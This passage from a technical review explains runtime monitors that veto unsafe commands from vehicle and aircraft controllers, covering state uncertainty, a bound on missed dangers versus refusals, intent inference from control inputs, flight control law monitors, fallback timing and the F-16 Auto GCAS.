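| Models how the uncertainty changes | 1.55% | 0% | 0.49 |

The large fixed margin was as safe as the more elaborate method but kept the drone much farther away than necessary. In a harder test, with deliberately poor sensors and a pursuer trying to cause a collision, the elaborate method was also very cautious, intervening in 91 to 100 per cent of runs, although only 25 to 31 per cent ended in a collision without any filter. The drone problem had nine variables, too many for a grid, so Paudel and Borquez trained a neural network to represent the boundary, which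 again leaves a learned component to verify.

### Commands that are safe in every possible state

Once the monitor has a set of possible states, it can adapt the one-step test by passing a command only if that command is safe in every state in the set. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, describes a conservative guardrail this way. Wan and colleagues write the rule as an intersection. If C is the set of possible states and A(x) is the set of commands that are safe in state x, the monitor may pass only commands that belong to A(x) for every x in C.

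The vehicle's sensors read a distance of 30 m and a speed of 18 m/s, with errors of at most 0.5 m and 0.3 m/s. The true distance is between 29.5 and 30.5 m, and the true speed is between 17.7 and 18.3 m/s. A shorter distance and a higher speed are always worse, so the monitor tests only the worst combination, 29.5 m and 18.3 m/s.

The controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². In the next step the vehicle would cover 1.84 m and reach 18.5 m/s, from which it needs another 28.52 m to stop. The total is 30.36 m, and only 29.5 m is assured, so the monitor vetoes a command that it passed with 59 cm to spare when the state was known exactly. It also vetoes holding a steady speed, which needs 29.74 m, and passes only braking of about 0.8 m/s² or more. The original command would pass only if the measured distance were at least 30.86 m, compared with 29.41 m when the state is known exactly. Uncertainty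 adds 1.45 m to the required distance, or about 0.08 seconds of driving.

The proof that the vehicle never hits the wall still holds. The true state is one of the possible states, so a command that is safe at all of them is safe at the true one. If the monitor vetoes the command, full braking keeps the vehicle in the safe set even when its exact position is unknown. A fallback that has to steer or land needs more care because it also relies on a state estimate.

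Better sensors make the set C smaller, so the monitor still passes every command it passed before and may pass more. As long as C contains the true state, poor sensors cause more vetoes without making accidents more likely.

Uncertain measurements can leave the monitor with no safe command to approve. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) gives the example of a plant that must stay between −1 and 1 on a line and tends to drift outwards. Near 1 the command has to push the plant left, and near −1 it has to push it right. If the estimate is so imprecise that the plant could be near either end, no command is safe in both places.

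Choosing a safe command whenever one exists does not prevent this. In another simulation, Nanayakkara and colleagues did so, and from several starting points the plant still drifted into a region where no safe command existed. Their remedy is to keep the plant inside a smaller set where a common safe command always exists. The method assumes a single control input of unlimited strength, so it doesn't apply directly to brakes and rudders, which have limits.

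Uncertainty about the state is not a problem in the example of the vehicle and the wall, because braking harder is safer in every state. That would no longer be true if a lorry were close behind.

### When two states look alike

Wan and colleagues prove that no monitor, however clever, can escape the cost of ambiguous measurements. Take two states, and a command that is safe in the first and dangerous in the second. Three numbers describe the monitor's position:

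- α is the missed-danger risk, an upper limit on the probability that the monitor passes any dangerous command in the dangerous state.
- β is the refusal rate, an upper limit on the probability that it refuses the safe command in the safe state.
- δ is the distinguishability of the two states, as measured by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two states give to any one event the monitor could observe. It is 0 if the states produce measurements with identical statistics and 1 if the monitor can always tell them apart.

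The theorem states that

α + β + δ ≥ 1

The proof takes four steps.

1. In the dangerous state, passing the command is an error, so the monitor passes it with probability at most α.
2. The monitor's decision depends only on what it observes (and perhaps on random numbers of its own). Moving from the dangerous state to the safe one therefore changes the probability of passing the command by at most δ.
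3. In the safe state, the monitor thus passes the command with probability at most α + δ.
4. By the definition of β, it passes the command there with probability at least 1 − β. So 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the theorem.

Nothing in the proof depends on how the monitor works, on its computing power or on the shape of the noise.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at exactly 18 m/s and the controller proposes 2 m/s², which is safe only at distances of 29.41 m or more. The monitor has to distinguish 29.6 m from 29.2 m with one distance reading, whose error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. For these two distances δ is about 0.31, so a monitor with a missed-danger risk of 0.1 per cent must refuse the safe command at 29.6 m at least 68 per cent of the time. Twenty-five independent readings would raise δ to about 0.95, if the model could project the older ones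 to the present without error.

More readings do not help if the two states produce the same ones. Suppose the vehicle is 42 m from the wall at 18 m/s, on a road that may be dry (braking at 6 m/s²) or wet (4 m/s²). Holding its speed for another step is safe on the dry road but not on the wet one, where it would be 40.2 m from the wall and need 40.5 m to stop. While the vehicle holds its speed, its distance and speed sensors give the same readings on both roads, so δ is 0. A monitor that passes the command 99 per cent of the time on the dry road therefore passes it just as often on the wet one.

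A brief, hard test of the brakes farther back would have revealed the difference. Wan and colleagues allow for such tests by letting δ depend on how the monitor gathers evidence. The ambiguity is final only if no permitted test can separate the states. As they acknowledge, control theorists had reached a similar conclusion for discrete-event systems by 1988. Their new contribution is to quantify exactly how much is lost when the monitor can only partly tell states apart.

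Wan and colleagues give three ways out, none of which requires the monitor to settle the question while the plant is running:

- Engineers can exclude the dangerous state by design. If the vehicle runs only on a covered track and the safety case shows that the track stays dry, the monitor can drop the wet road from its set of possible states.
- The monitor can pass only commands that are safe in both states. At 42 m, braking at 1 m/s² is safe on either road, so the controller can stay in charge without anyone knowing which road it is.
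- If no such command exists, the monitor can hand over to the fallback. This has to happen early enough for the fallback to work in the worse state. On the wet road, full braking has to begin at least 40.5 m from the wall.

The list is complete only for monitors that must guard against every possible state. An operator who accepts a small risk has other options, but the inequality still applies to those.

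### Three monitors for a taxiing aircraft

Collins Aerospace combined several of these ideas in a demonstration of an aircraft taxiing under the control of a neural network. The demonstration was part of a programme run by DARPA, the American military research agency, and used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. The network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centre line from camera images, and the steering followed that estimate. The monitor had to keep the aircraft on the pavement without stopping it unnecessarily, because a stopped aircraft on a runway is also a hazard.

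Three monitors estimated the cross-track error, the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line, by conventional methods:

- The GPS monitor added up the aircraft's velocity over time. This was the preferred source.
- The vision monitor looked for the centre line in images, using edge and pattern detection rather than a neural network. It took over when GPS was missing or less accurate, and its estimate also served to reset the GPS position.
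- The inertial monitor added up measured accelerations, starting from the best recent estimate of the other two. It took over when both were unavailable.

Inertial estimates come last because their errors build up quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration produces a position error of 0.5 m after ten seconds and 18 m after a minute.

A selector continually chose the estimate with the highest confidence. A contingency manager used that estimate to predict where the aircraft was heading and issued one of three commands: NORMAL, SLOW or HALT. Collins Aerospace generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

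SLOW is a useful addition to a plain veto because it shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network to improve its estimate and for the monitors to reduce their uncertainty. Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, which helped determine when the system could return to normal operation after slowing or stopping.

The team deliberately trained the network badly to produce dangerous behaviour. One version had seen only morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, and another had seen only afternoon images and had to taxi at noon. The monitor intervened in both cases, and Collins Aerospace reports that it maintained safety. This is good evidence that the arrangement can work, but the published slides omit the number of runs and the rates of missed dangers and false vetoes. Failures caused by lighting are also a fairly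 easy test for a monitor that gives priority to GPS. A harder test would remove GPS and use conditions that hide the centre line from both the network and the vision monitor.

The company later applied the approach to collision avoidance, where the monitor also needs the state of a second aircraft. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system that predicts the paths of both aircraft, checks whether the network's plan keeps them far enough apart, and can choose a backup planner's route instead. The test cases again included a deliberately defective network.

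### Corrupted measurements

Choosing the most confident estimate works only if the confidence figures are accurate. If each source supplied guaranteed bounds, the monitor could use the overlap between them instead. Suppose GPS puts the aircraft 1 to 3 m left of the centre line and vision puts it 2 to 4 m left. The aircraft must then be 2 to 3 m left. If the intervals do not overlap, at least one source is wrong, but the monitor cannot determine which from two sources alone.

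*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) gives an exact condition for how many corrupted measurements a monitor can tolerate. The result applies when up to q measurement channels may report arbitrary values, nobody knows which ones, and the others are free of noise. A monitor that interrupts the controller only when the state has left a predefined trigger region can then keep the plant safe if and only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining ones still determine the quantity that the safety test uses. This property is called 2q-sparse observability.

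The number is 2q rather than q because two explanations of the same readings may each treat a different set of q channels as corrupt. Only the channels that neither explanation treats as corrupt can be used to choose between them. With one corrupt channel and three sensors that each measure the distance to the wall, removing any two sensors leaves one, which still determines the distance, so the condition holds. With only two sensors, none remains and the condition fails.

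Like the condition Mousavi and colleagues use, this one concerns only the safety-relevant quantity, so it is weaker than requiring recovery of the full state. It is still necessary when sensors are noisy, but Al-Eryani no longer claims that it is sufficient in this form. If it fails, a safe state and an unsafe one can produce identical measurements. Then δ is 0, and the monitor cannot ensure safety without vetoing some safe commands.

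## Estimating the desired state and inferring intent from control inputs

A good state estimate gives the monitor the plant's position and speed, but not the state the operator wants the plant to reach or the state the controller is steering it towards. The operator's target is usually easy to obtain because somebody set it. It is much harder to infer the controller's target from its commands, which are often consistent with several targets.

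### Two targets and an envelope

Suppose the operator's stopping line is 10 m short of the wall, and the controller's target is 5 m behind the wall. When the vehicle is 100 m away, its position and speed are well inside the approved envelope, even though the controller is driving it toward a collision. But a mismatch between the targets isn't necessarily dangerous. If the controller's target were 4 m short of the wall, the vehicle would overrun the operator's line by 6 m and still stop safely.

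Air traffic control has long made this kind of comparison, called conformance monitoring, to check that aircraft follow their assigned routes. Reynolds and Hansman (2002), in *Conformance Monitoring Approaches in Current and Future Air Traffic Control Environments*, describe an aircraft by its position, velocity and acceleration, and by its "intent" states, which are its current target (such as the heading the autopilot is steering for), its planned trajectory and its destination. A clearance can assign a heading, a whole flight plan or only a destination, so the monitor has to compare what the clearance assigns with the corresponding state of the aircraft. For example, an aircraft detouring around a storm has an unexpected heading but the right destination.

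The monitor can usually determine the operator's desired state by reading a dial, a cleared altitude or the position of a stick. It should read this input at the source rather than use the controller's copy, for the same reason that it should not use the controller's state estimate. Intent is harder to infer when an instruction allows many paths, such as a clearance to descend at the pilot's discretion, or when an operator mistypes a setting and the panel shows something they don't want. The monitor can catch only the most obvious of these mistakes, such as a stopping line set behind the wall.

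To measure conformance, Reynolds and Hansman divide each deviation by the largest deviation that normal flight should produce, and average the results over the n quantities that the monitor observes:

residual = (1/n) × sum of |observed − expected| / permitted deviation

A residual above 1 suggests that the aircraft is not following its clearance. In their example, the permitted deviations are 0.5 nautical miles sideways, 5 degrees in the direction of travel, 10 degrees of roll and 10 degrees in the autopilot's target direction. If the autopilot has just received a target direction 40 degrees off the cleared course and the aircraft has not yet begun to turn, the first three terms are zero and the fourth is 4, so the residual is already 1. A residual computed only from radar position would be zero.

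This early warning is possible because an autopilot stores its target as a number that the aircraft can transmit. A neural network that turns camera images into steering angles may contain no such number. Some Simplex designs require the controller to supply its next few seconds of commands, which would help. Without those commands, the monitor has to infer the target from behaviour.

### Forecasts that need no target

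The one-step test already includes a forecast, but only for one command. A command to hold 18 m/s at 100 m from the wall passes whether or not the controller will brake later.

The monitor can look further ahead by assuming that the plant will go on moving as it has been moving. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, do this without a model of the plant or the controller. From the last few observed states they estimate how fast each quantity is changing, how fast that rate is changing, and so on, and then they continue the curve. With three readings x₋₂, x₋₁ and x₀, taken τ seconds apart, the calculation is

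rate = (x₀ − x₋₁)/τ

change in rate = (x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂)/τ²

forecast after s seconds = x₀ + rate × s + change in rate × s²/2

Suppose the vehicle is 60 m from the wall at 18 m/s and is braking steadily at 4 m/s². A linear forecast, which uses only the current speed, predicts a collision in 3.3 seconds, but a forecast that also includes the deceleration predicts that the vehicle will stop after about 40 m, well short of the wall.

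The straight-line forecast is the standard "time to collision" measure in automated driving. Henzinger and colleagues compared it with their own method on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car, which counted as unsafe within half a metre of the track's edge. Some of the car's controllers followed a planned path. Others steered towards the widest gap ahead, which made the car move less smoothly. The table shows missed dangers as a share of the moments when the monitor should have warned, and false alarms as a share of the moments when it should not have.

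| Controllers | Look-ahead | Missed dangers, curve | Missed dangers, straight line | False alarms, curve | False alarms, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following | 0.5 s | 0.1% | 4.6% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Path-following | 1 s | 0.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Gap-seeking | 0.5 s | 0.7% | 19.2% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Gap-seeking | 1 s | 0.3% | 8.9% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

The curve missed far fewer dangers than the straight line throughout, but it raised more false alarms when the car moved jerkily. Doubling the look-ahead time multiplied the curve's false alarms by five to seven. The error bound that Henzinger and colleagues derive explains both effects. For a second-degree curve, part of the bound is proportional to the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and to the cube of the look-ahead time, so doubling the time multiplies that part by eight. Prediction was easier for a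 simulated F-16, which moves more smoothly. With a look-ahead of 1.65 seconds, the curve missed no dangers and gave false alarms in 0.06 per cent of all time steps, compared with 0.88 per cent for the straight line.

These forecasts take at most about two milliseconds, so a monitor can easily run them. But they don't use the commands, and they fail whenever the controller changes course.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, check a neural controller's progress using a certificate function, which assigns a number to every state. One kind, a Lyapunov function, is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and must keep falling until the plant reaches the goal. If it stops falling before then, either the controller is not heading for the goal or the certificate is wrong. The certificate can be wrong because it is also a neural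 network. A separate monitor estimates the time left before a safety violation and warns when that time is short. Yu and colleagues use the warnings to collect data for retraining rather than to veto commands.

The choice of certificate affects how early the monitor can detect a wrong target. If the vehicle's monitor checked only that the distance to the operator's line was shrinking, it would not detect a target behind the wall until the vehicle crossed the line, because both targets lie in the same direction up to that point.

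### Fitting a target to the commands

To distinguish two targets in the same direction, the monitor has to look at how strongly the controller acts. Suppose that a plant moves along a line, that x is its position, and that the controller follows the rule

u = K(r − x)

Here r is the controller's target and K is its gain, which sets how strongly it reacts to each unit of distance from the target. Suppose the monitor observes the state x = 10 and the command u = 2. If K is 0.5, the target is 10 + 2/0.5 = 14. If K is 1, the target is 12. With a limit at 13, the monitor should raise an alarm if K is 0.5 but not if K is 1, and the observed command fits both.

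A second reading appears to determine both K and the target. At x = 11 the command is 1.5, so the command fell by 0.5 when the position rose by 1. K is therefore 0.5 and the target is 14. If K were 1 and the target 12, the command would have been 1.

But this conclusion assumes that the controller did not change between the readings. The two commands are equally consistent with K staying at 1 while the target moved from 12 to 12.5, which is still within the limit. An operator may change the setting, a planner may move on to its next waypoint, and a learning controller may update its weights. More readings help only if the monitor can bound how fast the target and the gain change, and engineers may have no way to justify such a bound when the controller is a neural network.

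Sensor noise also causes larger errors than one might expect. With these two commands, the solution for the target is

r = 4x₂ − 3x₁

where x₁ and x₂ are the two positions. If each position can be wrong by 0.1, the target can be wrong by 0.7. If each can be wrong by 0.2, the target could be anywhere from 12.6 to 15.4, and the monitor again cannot tell which side of the limit it is on. Readings farther apart would reduce the error, but they would also allow more time for the controller to change.

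The monitor also cannot use the inferred target to distinguish a wrong target from a wrong measurement. If the controller's sensor reads too high by e, the controller commands K(r − x − e), which is exactly what a healthy controller with the target r − e would command. The plant goes to r − e in either case, so the monitor can still predict where it will end up. An engineer who wants to repair the fault would have to compare the controller's sensor with another one to find out which fault it is.

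If the possible targets form a short list, the monitor can try each in turn. Reynolds and Hansman propose this for an aircraft that has left its cleared route. The monitor reruns its model with other routes or autopilot modes until the residual is as small as possible. They note that even when this fails to identify what the aircraft is doing, it can rule out some explanations. In one of their test cases, an aircraft flying at 300 knots turns 60 seconds late at a waypoint. For that minute, in which it covers five nautical miles, the monitor cannot distinguish it from an aircraft that is not going to turn at all.

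### Recovering the objective behind the commands

The rule u = K(r − x) is a guess about the form of the controller. Inverse optimal control starts from the more general guess that the controller minimises some cost function, and infers that function from the controller's behaviour. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) recounts how Kalman posed the problem in 1964 for linear plants with quadratic costs. He asked whether any cost function of this kind makes the observed control law optimal, and whether only one does.

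For a plant with one state variable, such a cost adds up the following quantity over all the time steps:

Q(x − d)² + Ru²

The target is d, Q is the penalty for being away from it, and R is the penalty for effort. A large Q relative to R makes the controller react strongly, so the ratio of Q to R acts much like the gain K above.

*Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) recovers the penalties and the target together. Some ambiguity remains however much data is available. Doubling both Q and R leaves every command unchanged, so only their ratio can be recovered. Any component of the target that doesn't affect the cost can't be recovered either. For example, if the cost penalises errors in position but not in speed, a target speed can't be inferred from the commands. This ambiguity matters little for a monitor, because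 it doesn't affect what the controller does.

The conditions for recovering the rest are a bigger obstacle. Li and colleagues assume a known linear plant, a fixed target and a known planning horizon, which is the number of steps over which the controller minimises its cost. For a plant with n state variables, their guarantee also requires at least n + 1 runs towards the same target from suitably varied starting points. The vehicle has two state variables, so it would need at least three runs, but a monitor in service usually observes only one approach to the wall. Several runs are necessary because such a controller reacts differently as the end of its horizon approaches, and one run gives only one reading for each step.

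When the conditions hold, the method is fast and accurate. Li and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated cases of a vehicle balancing on a lever, with random settings and random disturbances but no sensor noise. Using five short runs per case, they recovered the cost function and target in about 2.6 milliseconds, with a relative error below one in a million. With sensor noise, the error falls only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. For a noisy simulation of six agents moving into formation, they used 1,300 runs.

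If the monitor also lacks a model of the plant, it faces a further ambiguity. Suppose the state changes at the rate ax + bu, with a and b unknown, and the controller always applies u = −2x. The observed rate is then (a − 2b)x. If it equals −x, the plant could have a = 1 and b = 1, or a = 3 and b = 2, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (Yu and Ni, 2026) shows that a gain that varies enough over time resolves this ambiguity. The paper defines three indices that measure how varied the states are, how much the gain varies, and how clearly the behaviour distinguishes one cost from another. Its error bounds worsen rapidly as any of the three approaches zero. Steady, repetitive operation, in which most plants spend most of their time, is therefore the least informative kind.

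*Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) shows that recovering a controller's cost is in general an ill-posed problem, meaning that different costs can produce the same behaviour. The control gain computed from the estimated cost still converges to the true gain as data accumulate. A monitor can therefore forecast the next command without identifying the true objective, as long as the plant and controller stay the same. If the road becomes wet, costs that produced the same commands on a dry road may produce different ones, so the monitor would need the correct cost.

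All these results are for linear plants whose controllers minimise a cost of the assumed form. A network trained on camera images may not minimise such a cost. A fitting procedure can still return a target for it, and a monitor that relied on that target would be acting on an artefact of the method. The monitor must at least check how well the fitted cost reproduces the commands, and treat the commands as unexplained if the fit is poor.

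### A monitor that reads the pilot's demand

In aircraft under manual control, the monitor can infer the pilot's intent from the stick inputs and compare it with what the aircraft does. In 2024, Hübener and Luckner of TU Berlin and Weber of the aircraft supplier Liebherr reported a large simulation test of this approach in *Evaluation of an Independent Flight Control Law Monitor*. Their monitor checks for errors in the control laws, the software that turns the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces.

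The monitor has 24 checks. Five detect only violations of limits such as maximum speed or bank angle. Ten compare the aircraft's response with the pilot's demand. One of these ten raises an alarm if the pilot pushes the stick more than halfway to the right and the aircraft rolls to the right at less than 3.4 degrees per second. Six test whether the commands to the control surfaces are plausible, and three compare the commands with those of a simpler backup control law.

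Hübener and colleagues ran the monitor on a model of a regional jet, with control laws that had flown on the real aircraft. They injected 26 kinds of failure in 857 tests. To count false alarms, they flew the model without failures in another 1,348 tests, through aggressive manoeuvres, gusts and turbulence.

| Kind of failure | Share of tests in which the monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| A control surface command runs away (16 failures) | 97–100% |
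| A protection function acts in the wrong direction (2) | 100% |
| The control law overreacts, in roll or in pitch (2) | 100% and 92% |
| The elevator or aileron command freezes (2) | 92% and 80% |
| A protection function activates when it should not (4) | 80%, 75%, 67% and 37.5% |

The failures in the last row most resemble having a wrong target. A protection function takes over near a limit, for example to pull the nose up when the aircraft is flying too fast. If it activates by mistake, the control law responds sensibly to a situation that does not exist. This behaviour is harder to recognise than a runaway rudder command.

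In the worst case, the protection against extreme pitch angles activated in steady flight, and the aircraft stopped responding to the pilot's pitch commands. The aircraft kept flying steadily, so no limit check could trigger. A check on whether the flight path follows the stick should have caught the failure, but it becomes active only when the pilot moves the stick more than halfway, which the test manoeuvres did not require. Comparing the elevator command with the backup law's command would have worked with a lower threshold, but that would have caused more false alarms.

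Only one of the 24 checks detected this failure. It compares the nose's movement with the direction the pilot demands, and it was also the least reliable check in the monitor, with false alarms in 15.5 per cent of tests under normal operating conditions. Only one other check gave false alarms in those conditions, in 1.4 per cent of tests. Hübener and colleagues conclude that the nose-direction check is not worth improving and leave it out of the simpler monitor they recommend. Unless they improve another check, that monitor would miss the pitch failure every time.

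The checks on the pilot's demand did not always give early warning either. To reduce false alarms, Hübener and colleagues made several of them wait for confirmation before raising an alarm. In most failures the aircraft left the normal flight envelope during the wait, which switched these checks off. Direct comparison with the backup law worked better, and it was much faster than the limit checks. But it needs a second control law that gives roughly the right answer, which a learning controller may not have.

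This is good evidence that comparing behaviour with a known demand can reveal many faults. It is weaker evidence about learning controllers, because the control laws were conventional and the monitor never had to infer a target. The tests also covered only the period up to the alarm, so they don't show whether a switch to another control law would have come in time.

### Whether to infer intent at all

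The proof that the vehicle never hits the wall does not depend on the operator's or the controller's target. If the envelope and the plant model are correct, inferring intent therefore cannot make the vehicle any safer, which supports Alves and colleagues' objection to second-guessing the automation. Inferring intent can improve safety only if the envelope or the model is sometimes wrong, because reacting earlier then leaves more room for error.

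In the example with the target behind the wall, the vehicle starts 100 m from the wall at 18 m/s, and the controller brakes at a constant 1.54 m/s², which would stop it 5 m behind the wall. The one-step test passes every command for the first 8.6 seconds. It then vetoes one about 2 m from the wall, when the vehicle is moving at nearly 5 m/s, and full braking stops the vehicle just in time.

Stopping at the operator's line would take even braking at 1.8 m/s², and the controller is braking less than that. A monitor that infers intent could raise an alarm immediately, but the alarm would rest on a guess about how the controller brakes. The controller might brake gently at first and harder later. After three seconds, it could still stop at the line by braking at 2.1 m/s², which no passenger would find unusual.

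A better option is for the monitor to use the operator's target without inferring the controller's, by calculating the stopping distance for the line as well as for the wall. About 6.6 seconds after the start, 15 m from the wall, the vehicle is going too fast to stop at the line even with full braking. The monitor can therefore detect, two seconds before the veto, that the vehicle will overrun the line whatever the controller does.

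Those two seconds matter if the road is wet and the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 4 m/s² instead of the 6 m/s² in the monitor's model. In that case, a monitor that waits for the one-step test to fail lets the vehicle hit the wall at more than 2 m/s. If the monitor instead orders full braking when the vehicle can no longer stop at the line, the vehicle stops about 7 m short of the wall. The operator's desired state is therefore a useful second boundary, as long as the operator intended to stop at the line and has not changed plans.

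A swerve around an obstacle is hard to forecast. Suppose a car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s to avoid a cyclist and is 2 m from the edge of the road. A straight-line forecast puts it off the road in 1.3 seconds, and a target fitted to the last few steering commands may well lie beyond the kerb. A monitor that blocked the manoeuvre on these grounds could cause the collision the controller was trying to avoid. The envelope test is better here because it checks whether the car can still stop moving sideways before it reaches the edge. If the tyres can slow the sideways motion at 3 m/s², the car needs less than 0.4 m to do so, and the command passes.

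Reynolds and Hansman (2003), in *Investigating Conformance Monitoring Issues in Air Traffic Control Using Fault Detection Approaches*, used flight-test, operational and simulator data and found that better surveillance makes monitoring more effective in steady flight. Monitoring is much harder while an aircraft is turning, climbing or changing speed, because both the clearance and the model of the aircraft are then less certain. They suggest clearer procedures, more detailed models or direct access to the aircraft's intent states. The swerving car's controller could likewise share its intent by reporting the cyclist, but the monitor would then need its own sensors to confirm that the cyclist exists.

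A slow drift is hard to detect because nothing looks abnormal at any moment. Suppose the controller's target moves sideways from the centre of the lane by 1 cm per second, and the car has 1 m to spare. A forecast half a second ahead predicts a shift of 5 mm, which is far too small to raise an alarm. The envelope test would not trigger for about 100 seconds. A monitor that compares the controller's behaviour with a baseline of its recent behaviour may never react, because the baseline drifts along with the car.

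Comparing the car's position with the operator's fixed reference works much better here. If position readings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m and arrive ten times a second, their average over ten seconds has a standard deviation of only 5 cm. The average offset reaches 20 cm, or four standard deviations, about 25 seconds after the drift begins. The car still has 75 cm to spare at that point. Averaging does not help if the sensor itself is drifting, and the monitor would then need a second, independent source to detect the error.

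## The veto: when to block a command and what to do next

A failed envelope test, or good evidence that the controller is heading for the wrong target, justifies blocking the command. Blocking is easy, but the plant keeps moving, so the monitor must also determine what the actuators do next.

### Why blocking is not enough

Suppose the vehicle is 28 m from the wall, moving at 18 m/s, and the monitor vetoes a proposal to accelerate at 2 m/s². The outcome depends on which command the actuators receive instead.

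| Command after the veto | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None, so the vehicle coasts | Hits the wall after 1.6 s at 18 m/s |
| The last approved command, if that was to accelerate at 2 m/s² | Hits the wall after 1.4 s at 20.9 m/s |
| The last approved command, if that was to brake at 4 m/s² | Hits the wall after 2 s at 10 m/s |
| Full braking at 6 m/s² | Stops 1 m short of the wall |

The last approved command may not be safe to hold after a veto, because the approval covered only one step, on the assumption that another check would follow a tenth of a second later. Holding is reasonable when an aircraft in level cruise loses a single message, but it is a poor choice when the plant is near its limits, which is where most vetoes happen.

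Stopping works for the vehicle because it can stay at rest indefinitely. But Hobbs and colleagues point out that the slightest disturbance can move a plant out of rest, so the fallback has to keep acting after the vehicle stops. For example, a car stopped on a slope needs its brakes on.

An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, because its wings need airspeed to produce lift. Its fallback has to end in a movement it can keep repeating, such as a circle. At 100 m/s in a 30-degree bank, the circle is about 3.5 km across, so the monitor has to act while the aeroplane still has that much clear air. Circling is safe only while the fuel lasts. Lazarus and colleagues simulated a drone with a cruder fallback, a parachute. Opening it ends the flight, so the monitor can use it only once.

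### How much time the monitor has

A fallback works only if it starts in time:

detection delay + decision delay + actuation delay < time left before recovery becomes impossible

For the vehicle at constant speed, the time left is (d − v²/(2b))/v. At 45 m from the wall and 18 m/s, that is one second. Suppose the monitor needs 0.2 s to detect the danger and 0.1 s to decide, and the brakes need 0.3 s to take hold. The vehicle covers 10.8 m in those 0.6 s, so it needs 37.8 m to stop instead of 27 m. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay, it needs almost 42 m. The monitor should use the larger figure unless it can cut off the controller's acceleration before the 0.6 s are up.

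The one-step test has little detection delay because it checks a command before the actuators receive it. A monitor that waits for signs of trouble in the plant's behaviour loses some of the time available to respond.

Having more fallback manoeuvres can let the monitor wait longer before intervening. Hobbs and colleagues mention a system for avoiding mid-air collisions that considers nine manoeuvres. A common approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then fly it. This delays the intervention as long as possible, but engineers have to verify every manoeuvre and the choice between them.

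### The F-16's automatic recovery

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, uses only one manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The system continually projects this recovery from the aircraft's current state and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over if the path would come within a safety margin of the ground. At a constant 400 knots, an aircraft pulling out of a 60-degree dive at 5g loses about 510 m of height, and each second of delay adds another 180 m to the loss.

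The primary controller here is a human, and the developers designed the timing around that. The pilot tests of 1995 gave them a window of 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. The system has to act within that window, even with all its delays and prediction errors. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. The pilot can also interrupt the manoeuvre.

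In the May 2016 rescue over Arizona, warnings alone would not have saved the student pilot, who was unconscious. At 12,500 feet and again at 11,000, the instructor, who was watching from another aircraft, radioed him to recover. An automatic voice in the cockpit also warned about the altitude. Auto GCAS took over at about 9,000 feet, as the instructor called for the third time. At the aircraft's average rate of descent, this was roughly four seconds after the first call. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

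On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm said that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. This is the latest count, but it may be out of date, since Lockheed Martin gives the same figures in a text that describes a June 2019 deployment as upcoming. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the count and Israel's plan to install the system on its own F-16s. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy will also install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

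These numbers can't be used to work out what share of crashes the system prevents, because that also depends on how many it failed to prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground. It estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of those deaths, but 12 rescues cannot confirm that estimate.

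The record is strong evidence that a late, automatic intervention can work in service. It is weaker evidence for learning controllers, because trained pilots rarely dive at the ground by mistake, whereas a badly trained network might approach the boundary on every flight. However, if the extra interventions do no harm, a network's monitor could act earlier than a pilot's, because a pilot might get annoyed by early interventions and switch the monitor off.

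### Missed dangers and false vetoes

A monitor that vetoes more readily misses fewer dangers but blocks more safe commands. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast the F-16 with a lift whose doors must not close on anyone. A false alarm in the lift does little harm because people can take the stairs, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid missing a person in the doorway. Lazarus and colleagues set their drone a penalty of one point for leaving the geofence and α for opening the parachute, so opening it is the better choice roughly when the chance of leaving would otherwise exceed α.

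A threshold usually sets this balance. Wind carried the unprotected drone out of its geofence in about a quarter of the flights. The simplest switch opened the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the fence. A larger distance prevents more escapes but also ends more flights that would have stayed inside. Better information can reduce both kinds of mistake. The learned switch, which also used velocity and wind, consistently did better than the fixed-distance one.

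The acceptable false-veto rate also depends on the fallback. If a monitor makes ten decisions a second and wrongly vetoes one safe command in 10,000, at random, it will make a false veto about every 17 minutes on average. This is a nuisance if the fallback briefly slows a car, but if the fallback ends a flight by opening a parachute, fewer than 3 per cent of one-hour flights will be completed.

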